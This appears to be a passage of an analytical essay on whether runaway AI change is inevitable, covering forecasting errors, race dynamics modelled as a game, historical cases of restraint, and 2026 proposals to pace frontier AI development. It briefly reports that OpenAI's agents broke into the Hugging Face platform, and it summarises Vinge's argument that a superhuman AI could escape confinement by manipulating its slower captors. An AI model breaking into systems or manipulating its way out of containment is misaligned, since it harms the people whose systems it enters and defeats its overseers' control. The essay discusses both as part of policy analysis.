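Technology forecasts err in different directions depending on the period and the question, so readers can't correct them by adding the same number of years to every date. Adding ten years would have improved many of Kurzweil's predictions but made Cotra's worse. Nor do forecasters consistently overestimate how quickly society will adopt technology and underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will grow. The forecasters for 2025 underestimated revenue, which depends on adoption. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, researchers later moved 15 to later dates, so the early respondents had apparently overestimated AI's abilities.

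Extrapolation is still useful, but a forecaster should allow for large errors in both directions and show how the forecast changes with the period of data used. A model's own uncertainty range is not enough, since the AI Futures Project's model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR later estimated. Surprises like this also weaken the case for treating slow change as the safe assumption, because skeptics who do so can be wrong by just as much.

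A fixed limit of ten years is probably the wrong kind of caution, because growth rates and the length of the available record vary. An economy growing by 3% a year completes less than half a doubling in ten years. At its latest rate, METR's time horizon would double 33 times, and the resulting increase of about ten-billionfold is surely not a sensible forecast. Errors also grow faster once a forecast extends further ahead than its record extends back, as Farmer and Lafond found for costs. The record of AI agents that can work for hours is less than two years old, so a forecast for 2030 is already past that point.

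## Whether the transformation is inevitable

The strong argument's fifth premise is that nothing people do will prevent runaway change. Someone who calls a technology inevitable can mean any of these claims:

- It is possible to build it.
- Somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides.
- Once it exists, its effects on society are fixed.

None of these claims implies the next. Nuclear power was possible and several countries rushed to develop it, but its effects depended on later decisions. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany shut its last ones in 2023. For AI, whether runaway change is possible depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research, which estimates haven't settled. The fifth premise is that somebody will build such AI regardless, and the usual argument for that is competition.

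### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge argued that a ban only gives someone else the advantage, and he expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety. A developer could build strict rules into a superhuman machine, but he expected the rules to make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. He didn't trust physical confinement either. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

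Yet Vinge did not believe the outcome was fixed. He wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions of the singularity, though, as with starting an avalanche, they may not know which nudge is right. If he was right that confinement would fail, people have to set most of those conditions before machines surpass them.

His argument works well against a ban by one country but less well against a ban by all of them, which is the case he describes when he imagines every government in fear. Each government would then have a strong reason to want a ban that also bound the others. Whether they could detect cheating is a practical question that an appeal to human competitiveness doesn't settle.

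### How a belief can drive a race

Fisher and Severini accept that people who believe AGI is coming are under immense pressure to build it first. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A simple game shows how this could happen. Two companies each decide whether to build a dangerous kind of AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose.

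*What a company gains from each combination of choices (illustrative figures)*

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company builds** | 8 | 4 |

Both companies do best if neither builds. A company that builds alone gains a lead but risks a disaster, and a company that holds back while its rival builds does worst. If a company thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and building is worth 8 − 4*p*, so building is the better choice whenever *p* is above one-third.

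A company that thinks its rival will probably hold back may still build this AI, because a 40% chance of being left behind is too high. The rival makes the same calculation, and when it sees the first company hiring and buying chips, it raises its estimate of the chance that the company will build. Both end up with a payoff of 4 when they could have had 10. A forecast that somebody is bound to build this AI can therefore come true just by raising each company's estimate that the other will build above one-third. With these payoffs, a forecast that everyone will hold back would also come true if both companies trusted it.

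Restraint gets harder with more companies. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them builds. If a single builder does as much damage as in the table, that chance is just high enough to make building the better choice.

If the reward for building alone is high enough, each company gains by building, whatever it expects the other to do. If that reward rises from 8 to 12, for example, building is worth 12 − 8*p*, which is more than 10 − 10*p* for every value of *p*. Both companies would still prefer that neither built, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses this term for the companies' actual situation.

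The difference matters for Fisher and Severini's hope that more modest forecasts would give governments and companies room to choose. Such forecasts could do so with the payoffs in the table, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing companies that build. Fear of a disaster also changes them, because it makes building alone less attractive.

The atomic bomb is a real example of a race that began with a mistaken estimate. The physicists who urged the United States to work on a bomb in 1939 feared that Germany would get one first. Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Americans didn't know this. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that there would be no German bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, even though the original reason for the work was gone, and the United States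 used the bomb against Japan the next year.

### A forecast that an industry planned around

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technology forecast that influenced its own outcome. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. In the early 1990s the American chip industry turned the trend into a schedule. Its roadmaps set out how small the features on a chip should be in each of the next 15 years or so, and what materials and machines this would require. Companies in Europe and Asia joined the roadmap effort later in the decade.

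A shared schedule helped because no company makes everything a chip needs. The maker of a new printing machine may spend years developing it, and can sell it only if the right chemicals and chip designs are ready at about the same time. Companies also competed to beat the scheduled dates. In the 1994 roadmap, chips with 180-nanometre features were due in 2001. The 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999, and the chips arrived that year. Moore called his law more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

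The roadmaps can't explain the whole trend, which was already more than 25 years old when they began. Some of their forecasts also failed. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010 and almost 29 by 2016, but faster chips got too hot, and in 2016 most processors still ran at less than 5 gigahertz. Planning helped the industry make features smaller, but it couldn't overcome the physical limits on clock speed.

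The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards. A race makes people try harder, but their success still depends on whether the technology is feasible.

### The critics of inevitability

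The AI Now Institute mainly objects that talk of AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". According to the institute, the argument that another company will build AGI if one doesn't gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI. The institute also points out that the promise of imminent AGI helps companies raise money for computing. A forecast could plausibly fulfil itself this way, but this fits poorly with the institute's view that the promise is mostly marketing. Investors' money has paid for real progress, which makes the promise more believable now than when companies first made it.

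Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, told the Carnegie Council that people wrongly treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. People build AI, she says, so they have options, "starting with the option of not building it". She adds that money invested in AI can't be spent on anything else. Dignum is right about humanity as a whole, but a small country can't stop American and Chinese companies from building AI, so for that country the comparison with weather is fairly accurate. She also observes that a very small group makes most of the decisions. This is more encouraging than she makes it sound, because a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than thousands.

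*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds the same fatalism in three texts that make different predictions about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to destroy humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance, and the Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to entrench inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev read all three as presenting the future as fixed unless the world adopts the writer's own remedy.

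That "unless" weakens the charge, because someone who warns that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes does not think the crash is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite better evidence from an earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this reinforces itself, because governments that have invested money and made promises then need results.

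Fisher and Severini also mention critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing like a religious believer. Among them are Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who wrote "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012). A fideist holds a belief on faith rather than reason or evidence. They compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that are remote in time and that the believer hasn't seen. They found that neither logical nor empirical arguments supported belief in the singularity. They concluded that believers were relying on faith, but not that the singularity won't happen.

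This objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because researchers have since begun to measure, roughly, how much AI speeds up AI research. It still applies to claims that the transformation is certain, because no measurement of AI could show that every future attempt to restrain it will fail.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", but he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns the technology's arrival and the second its results. However, the belief that powerful AI is bound to arrive can also be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of a leading AI company holds it.

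### Technologies that people have held back

Competition has not always caused a technology to spread or advance. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments in genetic engineering, and most laboratories complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby.

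None of these cases is very close to AI. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons only after several of them had built some. The biologists' pause was short and was meant to let the work resume safely. Human cloning offers little money or power to anyone who breaks the ban. Biological weapons do offer military power. The 1972 treaty against them had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous programme.

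AI would be easier to inspect than biological weapons in one respect. Training the strongest models takes chips that very few companies can make, housed in huge data centres that are much harder to hide than a laboratory growing bacteria. But this advantage shrinks as better software reduces the computing needed for a given level of ability, so governments that act early benefit most from it.

The US government has already held back the release of AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use the models but didn't stop either company from using its own models to develop better ones, which matters most for the feedback loop.

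### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical or political tools to slow the whole field. In effect, they accepted that companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. To change the payoffs, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools, but they did not ask for a pause.

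In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI development now made sense, though it had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

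Anthropic has since gone beyond endorsement and accepted a delay to its own work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development, but only after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

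These decisions count against the strictest form of Vinge's argument, in which competition forces every developer to go as fast as it can, but they don't show that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

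Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition can favour safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives only his own experience as evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that competition always rewards the more dangerous choice.

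### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because other research continues during the six weeks.

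Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model as Lifland to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI).

*Estimated delay from a waiting period that applies to each new frontier model*

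| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 2 months* |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months* |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

*\*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.*

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single postponement because it applies again with every new model. Research can still continue during the wait, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. These figures are rough because they come from the forecasting model that did not predict this year's speed-up at Anthropic. If AI contributes less to research than that model assumes, withholding the newest version from researchers would also have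 less effect.

The small numbers show only that these particular measures are weak, not that nobody can control the pace. Limits on computing power would probably have a larger effect, as the forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues suggest, unless better software compensated for them.

Some of Amodei's critics question the companies' motives, while others think he is asking for too little. Amodei mentions in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting regulation. They mean that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation can reward some uses and punish others. But Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

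The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), though he wants the car to stop.

Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If making AI safe takes a few extra months, the United States can slow down alone and stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, in which case only an international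 agreement would work. The American and Chinese governments have taken a small first step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Even a successful agreement might not refute the fifth premise, because it could delay runaway change without preventing it. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. Someone who thinks the transformation is inevitable could therefore support pacing without contradiction. But a ten-year delay would give researchers and governments far more time than Amodei is asking for, and they might use it to change what kind of AI arrives.
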